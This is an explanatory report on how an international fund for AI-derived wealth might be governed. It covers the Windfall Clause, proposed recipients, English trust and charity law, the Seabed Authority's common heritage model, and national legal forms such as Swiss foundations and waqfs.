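# Governing an international fund for AI-derived wealth: legal form, investment rules and oversight

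## What an international fund for AI wealth is, and who has proposed one

An international fund for AI wealth would receive part of the money made from advanced artificial intelligence and use it for people in every country. No such fund exists. Researchers and campaigners have proposed versions of one since 2019, usually describing where the money would come from in more detail than the institution that would hold it.

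The closest existing equivalent is the sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns. States usually start one when they earn more than they want to spend at once, often from oil or minerals. According to the British magazine Prospect, Texas had the first, in the mid-19th century, to pay for schools out of land sales. Norway started its own in 1990 to invest oil revenue, and it now manages well over $2 trillion. A fund's corpus is the capital that stays invested, as opposed to the money paid out each year.

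A sovereign wealth fund has one owner, serves one population, and follows rules that a single government can rewrite. An international fund would have no world government above it and no electorate, so its founders would have to design much of what a state already provides for its own fund. Several recent plans for AI funds are national. Common Dreams, a US news site, reported on Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for an American fund, and the MP Liam Byrne called for a British one in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, notes that the American plans raise questions about international inequality.

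### Why the money might have to cross borders

The argument for a fund starts with the possibility that profits from AI will gather in a few companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the University of Oxford, argues that automation could shift income from wages to company owners. It adds that AI may favour a few dominant firms, because serving one more customer costs little and a firm with many kinds of data can apply what its systems learn in one field to another. The report doesn't treat this as settled, because if skills transfer badly between fields, AI might produce a separate monopoly in each industry rather than a global giant.

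The leading AI firms are already concentrated in very few countries. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American-owned and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese. Most advanced chips are also in a handful of rich countries, and other countries have to rent time on them.

AI could cause losses in countries that receive little of the profit. In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova describes one way this could happen. Companies moved factories to poor countries because labour there was cheap. If machines undercut even the lowest wages, companies have a reason to bring production home, and the governments that lose those jobs often have the smallest tax base for softening the loss. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports that the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz gave a similar warning in 2021,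 but it also cites estimates that poorer countries may face less automation in the near term. The main worry for a garment-exporting country is therefore probably that it will lose the usual way out of poverty while the gains go elsewhere, rather than that it will face a wave of layoffs next year.

The size of the disruption is uncertain, but some sceptics now expect more of it than they did. In July 2026 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for his scepticism about AI and productivity, said that 10% job displacement within a decade was likely (Guggenheim 2026, *AI & Tech Brief*).

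A second argument for sharing across borders is that AI systems draw on workers, data, public research and natural resources from many countries, so the country where a firm has its headquarters does not obviously have the only claim on its profits. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) makes this point, although its model covers only the United States. The argument does not depend on job losses. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, 46% said the benefits should be shared because AI rests on shared human knowledge, while 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. The respondents were internet users and two-thirds of them were under 35, so they do not represent the world's population. The reason for sharing affects how a fund would be designed, because compensation suggests temporary payments to people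 whom AI has harmed, while a common inheritance suggests a lasting share for everyone.

In *The Windfall Clause*, the short paper that preceded the report, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) concede that taxing AI profits might be better overall. They reply that a tax mostly benefits the citizens of the state that levies it, whereas a private promise can pay out anywhere and needs a firm's consent rather than a political majority. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* raises a different objection, that policy should spread the opportunity to benefit from AI early on so that less inequality arises. That seems right, but it does not help much if the early effort fails, and the fund is a plan for that case.

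### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any enormous profits it ever earns. The company makes this promise before it has a serious prospect of such profits. The recipient of the money is the other party to the contract, so the promise is enforceable only if a recipient exists.

What a firm owes depends on its annual profit, before income tax, as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Tying the threshold to world output stops ordinary growth from turning an ordinary profit into a "windfall". O'Keefe and colleagues offer these brackets as an illustration:

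| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Portion of the profit within that bracket that the firm gives |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The rates are marginal, as in an income tax, so a firm that earns more always keeps more. A firm whose profit is a share *s* of world product, with *s* between 1% and 10%, owes 0.009% + 20% × (*s* − 1%) of world product.

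In their worked example, a firm makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when the world economy is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the profit.

No company has come near this. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of gross world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues found only one existing firm, Saudi Aramco, above 0.1% and none in history above 1%. The 1% rate in the second bracket is mainly for practice. A firm that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound, and the recipient can build its procedures while the sums are small.

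A company might sign partly to gain goodwill among staff, customers and governments, and partly because the promise costs little in advance. For a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the worked case, and then owing $488.12 billion every year for ever, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present expected cost at $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. (They reduce the payment by a tenth for each year of waiting. Dividing by 1.1 each year, the more usual way to discount at 10%, gives closer to $1.1 billion.) Delay can make signing more expensive, since a firm whose chance had risen to 10% would face ten times the expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called the project time-sensitive.

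The Clause's weak point is its definition of profit. Yelizarova thinks the original version is "likely insufficient", because firms can shift, hide or reinvest profits, and because chipmakers, cloud providers and companies that automate their own work may capture much of the gain without signing. The 2020 report offers two partial remedies. The contract can count the profits of the whole corporate group, and a firm that sells its AI business to an outsider owes a share of the sale price. Neither applies to companies that never signed. Jason Valenti, in *The Intelligence Dividend*, writes that the Clause "has mostly sat on the shelf since", and proposes starting with a small fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use.

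### Four tests and three possible recipients

Whatever the source of the money, somebody has to receive it. O'Keefe and colleagues set four tests for that body:

- **Effectiveness.** It should do the most good per dollar, or, on a narrower reading, repair the harm that AI itself causes.
- **Accountability.** Powerful people should not be able to steer the money to their own ends. Written reasons for decisions, a second signature on payments and legal duties on the managers would all help.
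- **Legitimacy.** The money is for everyone, so everyone should have some voice, perhaps through elections, international organisations or a right to sue.
- **Acceptance by firms.** The Clause is voluntary, so companies must be willing to sign. Public credit might persuade them, or some influence over the spending.

These tests soon conflict. A dollar usually does the most good in the poorest countries, but people elsewhere may object to receiving nothing. The report suggests keeping their support by guaranteeing an amount for projects in each country. Giving companies a say in the spending may win signatures, but it also gives influence to the actors the accountability test is meant to restrain.

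The report then sketches three recipients. One, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, is a grant-making body whose managers are experts in fields such as public health and economics. They look for projects that improve welfare at low cost. More than one manager must approve each grant, no manager may approve a grant that mainly benefits their own country, and a cap limits what any one nation can receive. This design is the most direct way to spend the money effectively, but it gives the public only a small role.

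The second sketch is the Windfall Trust. In a trust, trustees own assets but must use them for other people, the beneficiaries, or for a stated purpose. The beneficiaries of the Windfall Trust would be all living people, or perhaps all living adults, in equal shares. The trustees could hand out money, invest it for later beneficiaries, or even buy the company that pays in. Including everyone gives the trust a strong claim to legitimacy, but each share would be small. With about ten billion people alive in 2060, the $488 billion in the worked case would come to roughly $49 each. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how anyone would administer a trust of that size and whether the law would treat it as charitable.

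The AI for Good Fund spends its money on applying AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending hunger. An oversight body funds teams, called pods, in areas such as health, environment and infrastructure, and can merge or close them. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives might share the seats on its board. Because governments have already agreed on the goals, the fund doesn't have to decide what counts as good. The companies get a visible role, while people in need receive services rather than an entitlement.

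### What became of the Windfall Trust

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, took up the trust proposal and tried to put it into practice as a permanent fund. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that "belonged to all of humanity", in which everyone born would be entitled to a share of the capital. Income from the fund would go first to the most economically vulnerable and eventually guarantee everyone a minimum income. The institute listed its design tasks as legal and financial structures, investment principles, payout algorithms, governance frameworks and funding plans.

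Yelizarova, then at the Future of Life Institute, and two co-presenters outlined the project in an early summary on the website of the Foresight Institute, a technology research nonprofit. They listed five legal forms they still needed to learn about, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, the perpetual endowment of Islamic law. They expected to set up a first prototype within a year for about $100,000, assuming lawyers worked for free, and thought anything more sophisticated would take over five years.

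In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute was moving the work into a separate nonprofit, which took the name Windfall Trust. Despite its name, it now does policy work. It calls itself a "policy accelerator for the age of artificial intelligence", according to *Windfall Trust and the Economic Singularity*, a London Futurists podcast episode with its chief executive, Adrian Brown. In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, it presents a catalogue of possible government responses to economic disruption and promises help with country-specific plans. In July 2026 it brought 46 leaders from AI labs, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington to work through two scenarios, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. The following month OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced a grant for Windfall Trust's working groups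 in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, plus one on international coordination.

There is no sign that anyone is now setting up the legal entity for such a fund. None of these accounts mentions one under construction, and neither does *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some work on the idea continues. The survey on shared knowledge, a joint project with the Windfall Trust, asked people how a global fund should operate, and Yelizarova's essay argues for a global dividend but calls its institutional form "still experimental".

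Equal Right, a group that campaigns for basic income, proposes levies on AI revenue, chips and training data in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*. The fund would pay part of the proceeds to individuals as unconditional cash and put the rest into retraining and public services. The proposal leaves open the major question of whether the fund would pay at state, national or global level.

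### What the founders would have to settle

A trust is only one of the forms the fund could take. A foundation is a legal person with no owners, which a founder creates by setting aside assets for a purpose. A treaty organisation is a body that states create by agreement, with its own rights and duties under international law. A hosted fund is a pool of money that an existing body, such as the World Bank, keeps under separate governing rules. Some of these forms would require governments to take part, and the United Nations is already a possible sponsor. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) mentions both the Windfall Trust and Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a global fund for AI.

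In the worked case, $488 billion is due from one company. Who holds legal title to it, and under which country's law? If it belongs to everyone, can a person in Lagos or Lima claim a share, or only hope to benefit? The managers need to know whether they serve only people alive now or also those not yet born, how much risk they may take on their behalf, and whether they may hold shares in the company whose profits feed the fund. They also need a rule for how much to pay out each year and how much to keep in the fund, and someone must have the power to appoint and dismiss them. The government of the country where the assets sit may one day want to take them. Legal protection strong enough to keep that government out could also block a beneficiary with a good case against the managers.

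## Who the fund would belong to

The Future of Life Institute wanted its trust to belong to all of humanity. A lawyer could write that into a founding document in at least four ways, and each would give a fisher in Peru different rights.

| Legal meaning | What the fisher has | Who decides how to use the money |
|---|---|---|
| Each person holds a share | A definite part, which a court can enforce | Trustees, within terms that fix the shares |
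| The money is bound to a purpose | A chance of benefiting, but no share | Trustees or a board, within the purpose |
| States hold it for their people | Whatever Peru's government passes on | Governments |
| It is common heritage, which no state or person may claim | No share, and nobody else has one either | An institution that acts for humanity |

Founders can combine these arrangements. For example, a treaty could direct the money to governments and still restrict it to a specific purpose. But the founders have to decide early whether anyone holds a share in the fund, because that determines who can demand payment.

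### Why everyone might have a claim

The fullest moral defence of a worldwide claim is *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, which holds that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of its arguments starts from shared knowledge, and runs roughly like this:

1. No company could have built AI alone, because it rests on ideas that people worked out over centuries as well as on today's workers, data and public research.
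2. People who profit by drawing on a shared practice should make a fair return to it.
3. Publishing research is not always enough of a return, partly because some of it is too dangerous to publish.
4. Nobody can work out what each person contributed, so the return should go to everyone.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the second step in 1974. He argued that people who passively receive a public good do not have to pay for it. The paper argues that AI companies are not passive, since they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. Nozick was also mainly concerned with forcing people to pay, so his objection applies more to a tax than to a promise that a company makes freely.

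The fourth step seems weaker, because it is hard to see what a two-year-old on a remote island has contributed to machine learning. The paper suggests that children's claims may rest on the need to keep the world's stock of knowledge healthy, but that is a reason to fund schools and clinics, not to give each child a share. It also mentions an older idea, that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common. That idea easily includes the two-year-old, but many people don't accept it.

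A claim based on harm needs different premises: that AI causes losses, that those who profit should compensate the losers, and that someone can identify the losers. Identifying them is the hard part. States have met the same problem over deep-sea mining, which could hurt developing countries that mine the same metals on land. Their treaty provides for compensation, but Cooper notes in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a 2026 report for the International Seabed Authority, that a Russian research institute identified 13 countries likely to suffer most without working out how much they might need. That work covered only a handful of metals, and losses from AI would be harder to trace. When a call centre in Manila closes, the cause may be AI, a recession or a cheaper rival. A claim based on harm could cover everyone only if the harm were exposure to the risks of AI development, which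 nobody knows how to price.

Need is simpler to establish. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. If everyone has a right to food, shelter and basic health care, and governments fail to provide them, then the duty arguably passes to whoever is most able to help, which might include the owners of very profitable AI. The main objection is that this claim no longer applies once people have the essentials. Need is therefore a strong reason to give money first to people who lack the essentials, but a weak reason to say that the fund also belongs to people who are already well off.

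States might also agree to share for selfish reasons. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that the countries leading in AI want things from other governments, such as help with export controls, open markets and support for safety standards. Other governments want part of the gains. A bargain could leave both sides better off without requiring them to agree about justice. But each country's share would depend on what it has to offer, and a poor country that no AI power needs would get little. The payments might also stop if the leading states' interests changed.

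Inventors and investors have claims of their own, and *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* accepts that they may deserve more than other people, but it rejects an exclusive right to the benefits. It is also neutral about how to share those benefits, and cheap services, public programmes or cash could all satisfy the claim. So someone can accept every argument above for benefiting everyone and still deny that each person should own a piece of a fund. Personal shares need a further argument, probably that people trust a right more than a promise.

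### Could eight billion people hold shares?

English trust law is a useful test for personal shares because English courts have dealt with very large groups of beneficiaries. In 1986 the county council of West Yorkshire tried to set up a trust for any or all of the county's inhabitants, about two and a half million people. The court held that the trust was void. Lord Justice Lloyd was willing to assume that "inhabitant" was clear enough, but found the trust "quite simply unworkable" because the class was far too large. A trust for everyone in the world would have more than 3,000 times as many beneficiaries.

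The council's trust was discretionary, meaning the trustees could choose whom to pay. Trustees with that power have to survey the people they might choose, which nobody can sensibly do for millions. Giving everyone an equal share would remove the choice and much of this objection. However, trustees of fixed shares generally have to be able to list every beneficiary. No register of the world's population exists, and births and deaths would make any list wrong before the trustees finished it.

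A 2026 ruling on a trust for workers at a Kent paper mill suggests a way to avoid the size limit, though not a good one. According to Solicitors Journal's *Jennings v Appleby* (2026), two brothers of the Lloyd newspaper family created the trust in 1914 with £55,700, for the mill's employees, their dependants and their descendants. More than a century later, the trustees estimated that over a million people qualified. The judge, Master Brightwell, thought the trust had almost certainly become unworkable in practice, but held that it could be void for that reason only if it had been unworkable when it was created.

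If founders began with one small country and let the class grow, a court might well still count the billions of planned beneficiaries from the first day. Even if it did not, trustees in this position must, as Master Brightwell also held, survey the class as best they can and consider using their powers to pay the money out or end the trust. The mill's trustees chose to end theirs, and gave a clubhouse, a sports ground and about £890,000 to a local schools charity.

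#### Taking the money out early

A second rule comes from *Saunders v Vautier*, decided in 1841. A man had told his trustees to hold East India Company stock for a child until the child turned 25. The beneficiary asked for all of it at 21, then the age of majority, and won. Wilde (2023), in *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply*, explains how later courts widened the rule. Beneficiaries can now end a trust and take the property, whatever the founder wanted, if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to everything, and all agree.

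The fund as a whole is safe from the rule that lets beneficiaries break up a fund if they all agree. Eight billion people will never all agree, and many of them are children. A court can consent for children and for people it cannot yet identify, including the unborn, but not for an adult who refuses.

Individual shares are less safe. Wilde notes that beneficiaries can also use the rule on part of a trust if they are entitled to all of that part and removing it does not unduly harm the rest. An adult with a fixed, separate share could therefore ask for its capital value now instead of waiting for yearly payments. Founders can't just forbid this, since lawyers generally read an 1860 case, *Stokes v Cheek*, as holding that a trust's creator cannot exclude the rule. People in urgent need of money would have the strongest reasons to ask, and if enough people did, the fund's capital would run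 out.

Including future generations would help, because nobody's fraction is fixed while new people keep joining. It would also make the share much less like property. Someone who cannot sell their share, withdraw it or say how large it is has something closer to an expectation of payments. However, the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes a debate over whether existing beneficiaries can end a trust while someone still has the power to add new ones, and Jersey has amended its trust statute on this question.

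Under these rules, the more definite founders make each person's share, the harder it becomes to keep the capital together for people not yet born.

### What a charitable purpose solves, and what it costs

A charitable trust exists for a purpose, so unlike a private trust it does not need a list of beneficiaries. As she was dying in 2003, Sister Joseph Harding left her estate, close to £870,000, in trust for "the Black community" of four London boroughs. In *Gibbs v Harding & Ors*, everyone accepted that a private trust for so many people would be void, but Lewison (2007) upheld the gift as a charitable one.

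He relied on older cases in which judges had upheld gifts to the people of a place, including one to "my country England", by reading them as limited to charitable purposes. Lewison suspected that judges did this partly because dividing such a gift among all the inhabitants would usually give each of them too little for anyone to have intended it. A charity can also be valid even if it is somewhat vague about whom it serves, because the court can draw up a scheme to settle the details.

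None of those gifts was to the whole world. The founders of an AI fund would do better to name purposes that are clearly charitable, such as relieving poverty, than to hope that a court would read "humanity" as a charitable purpose. Lewison explained that courts supply a charitable purpose only where the giver has not stated a different one. Paying every adult the same amount, rich or poor, is a different purpose, and it is difficult to see as charity. The founders of the sketched trust for all living people would therefore probably have to choose between its universal dividend and charitable status.

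If the fund had a charitable purpose, the fisher in Peru would no longer hold a share that a court could value. In England, the Attorney General represents the charitable interest in court, and it would be strange for a member of one country's government to speak for humanity.

A charity's purpose is also hard to change. Property given to charity stays in charity, and courts can redirect it to a new charitable purpose only in limited circumstances. Wilde quotes a judge who complained in 1859 of having to uphold "charities of the most useless description". But he also gives a good reason for the limits, which is that if the Attorney General could change purposes at will, a government of the left or the right could divert the assets of charities it disliked. This protection would be valuable for a fund that might outlast many governments. Founders could make the fund more flexible by choosing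 broad purposes.

They would have less control over timing, and an order to save every dollar until 2075 might not be binding. The narrow form of the *Saunders v Vautier* rule, which lets people ignore an instruction to wait, does apply to charities. In a 1929 case, trustees were to save income under a will for 21 years before building homes for the aged poor of Scarborough, and the judge held that they were not strictly bound to wait. Wilde thinks the Attorney General can probably override such a delay too, although a 1936 decision went the other way.

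### Common heritage and the Seabed Authority

Instead of a trust, states could declare that the fund belongs to no one. They did this for the minerals of the deep seabed, and that is the closest precedent for dividing a new source of wealth among everyone. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed the idea in 1967, and states wrote it into the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

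Article 136 makes the seabed beyond national waters, and its resources, "the common heritage of mankind". Under Article 137, no state, company or person may claim any part of it. All rights in the resources belong to humanity as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority, whose members are 171 states and the European Union, acts on humanity's behalf. Article 140 requires the Authority to share the financial benefits fairly, with particular regard to developing states and to peoples who do not yet govern themselves. The treaty does not specify how to divide the benefits, so a 36-member Council recommends the sharing rules and the Assembly of all members approves them.

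#### Dividing the money between states

In 2022 the Authority's secretariat published three draft formulas. Each begins with a country's share of population and then adjusts it so that poorer countries get more. In 2023 the Authority's Finance Committee called one of them, the "geometric mean" formula, a useful starting point. In Cooper's worked figures for it, a country's payment is in proportion to its population divided by its income per head, within a minimum and a maximum. China has almost nine times as many people as Bangladesh but nearly six times the income per head, so it receives only about 1.5 times as much. These are some of the results if the Authority had $250 million a year to share:

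| State | Income per head | Yearly payment | Payment as % of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $1,916 | $40.8 million | 0.00159% |
| China | $9,320 | $17.0 million | 0.00013% |
| Bangladesh | $1,613 | $11.3 million | 0.00439% |
| Nepal | $925 | $3.4 million | 0.01335% |
| Germany | $47,639 | $198,000 | 0.00001% |
| Fiji | $5,760 | $28,788 | 0.00057% |

The ceiling and floor on payments matter as much as the formula. The ceiling limits India to 16.31% of the total, while the formula alone would give it more than a quarter. The floor gives Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, the same amount as Fiji. An AI fund that paid governments would face the same arguments over how much one very populous country may receive and whether every member must receive something.

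It would also have to trust the governments. Paying states is cheap and simple, as Cooper says, but any misuse then happens inside the recipient country, where the Authority has little control.

#### A common fund instead

The sums in the table are small, and even $250 million may be optimistic. Researchers at MIT modelled a typical mine and estimated that it would bring the Authority $90 million to $105 million a year, before the Authority pays its own costs and any compensation to countries that mine on land. Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, conclude that the current proposals would return almost nothing to developing countries. Greenpeace, which campaigns against deep-sea mining, commissioned that study, but Cooper, writing for the Authority, also thinks most countries would get too little to notice.

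This is the main argument for a Common Heritage Fund, which would keep the money together and spend it on things like ocean science and training. In July 2025, the Assembly asked for a worked-out concept. In Cooper's version, the formula caps what each eligible state can receive, and the state gets the money only when it submits a suitable project. A separate stream pays for research centres. Cooper also argues that because minerals can be sold only once, governments that spend the proceeds straight away leave later generations with neither the minerals nor the money.

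The small-sums argument would not apply to an AI fund that received hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument about later generations might apply if the AI windfall turned out to be temporary.

#### Where this stands in 2026

Nearly sixty years after Pardo's speech, nobody has received a payment from seabed mining. The Authority's Council met in March 2026 and left the mining rules and benefit sharing unresolved, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). In July, members of the Assembly asked to keep considering the full range of sharing methods alongside the common fund, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported. The scholars Jaeckel and van Doorn argue that the Authority is not allowed to approve any mining until it has agreed how to share the proceeds, according to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*.

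Meanwhile the money may go elsewhere. The United States never joined the treaty, and Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, writes that it has begun to license commercial recovery of seabed minerals under its own law. The Metals Company, whose site is probably the closest to production, has applied for American permits covering many of the areas where it holds exploration contracts with the Authority. NationofChange's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reported those applications as pending at the end of July. After the Authority began investigating whether the company was complying with its contracts, two of the company's subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the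 first contentious proceedings brought before the tribunal's seabed chamber.

For an AI fund, the common heritage principle seems more promising for protecting money than for raising it. States could declare the seabed common heritage because nobody had established ownership of it, and even so one powerful state is now acting outside the system. AI profits already have owners, mostly in that same state, and a declaration would not transfer the money. A company or government would first have to hand it over. The founders could then usefully borrow the language of Article 137 to stop any state or person from claiming the fund's capital.

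### Should benefits depend on accepting AI safety rules?

If states are going to bargain over the money anyway, they could ask for safety commitments in return. Dennis and colleagues describe tying benefits to compliance with safety protocols as a way to draw countries into international agreements. A dangerous AI system can do harm far from where it was built, so every country gains when others follow the rules. Yearly payments suit this purpose better than a single payment because the fund can suspend them. Companies and governments might also contribute more willingly if their money improved safety.

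The seabed treaty is a mild precedent for attaching conditions to payments. The draft formulas for sharing seabed revenue pay only states that have joined the treaty. The United States has not joined, so Americans would receive nothing, although they are as much a part of humanity as anyone else. But requiring a state to join the system that produces the money is a smaller demand than requiring it to change its national policy on AI.

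The most serious objection is that people would lose out because of decisions they did not make. A farmer under an authoritarian government has no say in its AI policy, and if her claim to a share of the fund rests on need or on shared knowledge, her government's refusal does not weaken it. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to push weaker states into policies against their own interests. This danger is greater if the powerful states also write the safety rules.

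In practice, a threat to withhold money would also put hardly any pressure on China, which is building frontier AI. Under the seabed formula, Nepal's payment is about 100 times as large as China's relative to national income, so the threat would put far more pressure on Nepal, which is not building frontier AI. Any fund that favours poor countries will have this problem. The threat might still be useful against a smaller country that could host data centres for developers avoiding rules elsewhere, or let restricted chips pass through.

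Conditions seem much easier to justify for some benefits than for others. Access to chips or powerful models can create risks directly, so it is reasonable to ask what a government will do with them before providing them. Large grants that a government manages itself could also carry conditions. Cash for individuals and basic health care should probably be provided without them. If the fund were a charity for relieving poverty, its trustees might also find it hard to justify withholding help from poor people to put pressure on their governments.

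## Trusts, foundations and companies under national law

An AI company that owed money under a Windfall Clause could create a recipient under one country's law, sometimes within weeks, without waiting for governments to agree on one. The choice of country and legal form would determine who owns the money, who can go to court over it and who can change the rules.

A trust is not a legal person, so its trustees own the assets in their own names. A foundation or company owns its assets itself and keeps them when its managers leave.

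### Five national forms

| Form | Who creates it | Who can change its rules | Who can enforce it | How long it can last | Tax on its income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charitable trust (England) | Anyone who gives assets to trustees for charity | Trustees, but a new purpose needs the regulator or a court | The Attorney General and the Charity Commission | For ever | None on income it spends on charity |
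| Non-charitable purpose trust (Guernsey, Jersey, Cayman) | Anyone who gives assets to trustees for a lawful purpose | Whoever the trust deed names, or a court | An enforcer under the deed | For ever | Usually little or none locally |
| Swiss foundation | A founder, by notarised deed or will | The supervisory authority, and sometimes the founder | The supervisory authority | For ever | None if it serves the public |
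| Company limited by guarantee (Britain) | One or more members, by registering it | Members with 75% of the votes | Members, plus the charity authorities if it is a charity | Until someone winds it up | Corporation tax, unless it is a charity |
| Waqf (Islamic law) | An owner who dedicates property | A judge, within narrow limits, or in many states a ministry | A judge or ministry | Usually for ever | Varies by country, often none |

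If the fund were an English charitable trust, English officials would have a large role in it. Someone in Lagos who thought the trustees were favouring their friends could complain to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. To sue, she would have to show an interest in the charity and get permission from the Commission or a judge.

English courts will not enforce most trusts for non-charitable purposes, because nobody is responsible for suing the trustees. Statutes in Guernsey, Jersey and the Cayman Islands solve this by requiring the trust deed to provide for an enforcer, who must hold the trustees to the purpose. Founders could use such a trust for the universal dividend, which probably would not qualify as charitable under English law.

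Cayman law goes further. Under the STAR regime, which dates from 1997, a trust can have purposes, beneficiaries or both, and only the enforcer can sue. Being a beneficiary does not in itself give anyone the right to go to court or see the accounts. This removes much of the difficulty of having eight billion beneficiaries, and it probably also stops an adult from withdrawing a share early. The drawback is that everyone in the world would depend on the enforcer. If the company that pays into the fund also chose the enforcer, the fund would fail the accountability test. Several enforcers, appointed by different independent bodies, would be safer. The Cayman Islands' reputation as a tax haven would also make it harder to persuade people that the fund belongs to everyone.

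A public authority supervises a Swiss foundation, so the foundation does not need an enforcer. For foundations that work internationally, the supervisor is normally a federal office in Bern, which reviews their yearly reports and can intervene if a board ignores its foundation's purpose. Since 2024 the Swiss Civil Code has listed who may complain to the authority about the board: beneficiaries, creditors, donors, the founder, and current and former board members, provided they have a legitimate interest. Someone who only hopes to benefit, such as a fisher in Peru, would probably not qualify.

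Swiss law allows a foundation's deed to reserve the founder's right to change the foundation's purpose after ten years. If the founder is a company, the right lapses after twenty years. An AI company that set up the foundation could use this right to redirect the money, although if the original purpose is for public benefit, the new one must be too. The right exists only if the deed includes it, so whoever negotiates with the company can insist on leaving it out.

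A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a token sum, often £1, if the company fails, and a charitable company pays its members no dividends. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, borrows through a company of this kind, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation. It is an English charity that sells bonds against governments' long-term pledges, and Gavi is its only member. An AI fund could have universities, aid groups or governments as members. The choice of members matters because three-quarters of them could later vote for rules that the founders would have opposed. If the company were a charity, the members would need the Charity Commission's consent to change its purposes.

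The waqf is much older than the other corporate forms here. Its founder gives up property permanently, and a manager spends the income on purposes the founder named. Classical jurists treated the founder's conditions as almost sacred, and a manager usually needed a judge's approval even to exchange one building for another. This permanence suits a fund for later generations, and the form would be familiar to well over a billion people. But a waqf's security depends on the state that enforces it. Egypt abolished family waqfs in 1952. A year later it put most charitable ones under a ministry, which could spend their income on purposes the founders had not chosen.

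### The giver's tax bill

A company deciding whether to sign will also consider its own tax. Under American law, a company can take a charitable deduction only for a gift to an organisation created in the United States. If the recipient is a trust rather than a corporation, it must also use the money inside the country. An American company that paid a Guernsey trust or a Swiss foundation directly would therefore usually get no charitable deduction. It could get one by paying an American charitable corporation that made its own decisions about grants abroad.

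The difference could be very large. American companies can deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income, but since 2026 they cannot deduct the portion of their gifts that falls within the first 1% of that income. Suppose the company in the Windfall Clause's worked case had taxable income equal to its $5 trillion profit, and today's rules still applied. It could deduct about $438 billion of its $488 billion payment, which would save it about $92 billion at the current 21% tax rate. So even if the main fund were elsewhere, its founders would probably want an American entity to receive the money first.

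### When a trust crosses a border

Many legal systems, including most in continental Europe and Latin America, did not develop English-style trusts. Suppose a trustee company in Jersey owns a building in Berlin on behalf of the fund and fails to pay its own debts, and a creditor claims the building in a German court. A Jersey court would reject the claim, because a trustee's own creditors cannot take trust property. A German court might treat the trustee as the ordinary owner, or look for the nearest German equivalent to a trust, such as a contract.

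The Hague Trusts Convention of 1985 requires member states to recognise foreign trusts, including trusts for a purpose, but does not introduce trusts into their own law. The person who creates the trust chooses the governing law. Other members must then accept at least that the trust's assets form a separate fund, that the trustee can sue and be sued as trustee, and that the trustee's personal creditors cannot take the assets. Switzerland joined in 2007, so its courts recognise a Jersey trust even though Swiss law has no trust of its own.

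Only about fourteen states belong to the convention, and Germany is not one of them. France and the United States signed but never ratified it, though American states have their own trust law. A member can refuse to recognise a trust whose main connections, apart from the choice of law and the trustee's location, are with countries without trust law. Members also keep their own rules on tax, insolvency and public policy.

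Founders can avoid most of this by having the trustees own shares in a holding company, which in turn owns the building in Berlin. German courts then deal with a company, a form they already recognise, and do not have to decide how to treat a trust. The shares still need to be in a country that recognises trusts, and each extra layer makes it harder for outsiders to see what the fund owns.

### How two health funds became Swiss foundations

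Governments and private donors have used a national legal form to run worldwide institutions. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began as a Swiss foundation in January 2002. Its founders wanted charities, companies and affected communities on the board alongside governments, which is easier in a foundation than in an organisation of states. The foundation's rules could also require decisions to have support from both the donor and recipient sides.

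The World Health Organization employed the new foundation's staff and provided administrative services until the end of 2008, while the World Bank held its money as trustee. In 2004 the foundation signed a headquarters agreement with the Swiss government, which gave it privileges and immunities like those of an intergovernmental organisation. In January 2006 President George W. Bush granted it privileges in the United States by executive order, under a 1945 law on international organisations.

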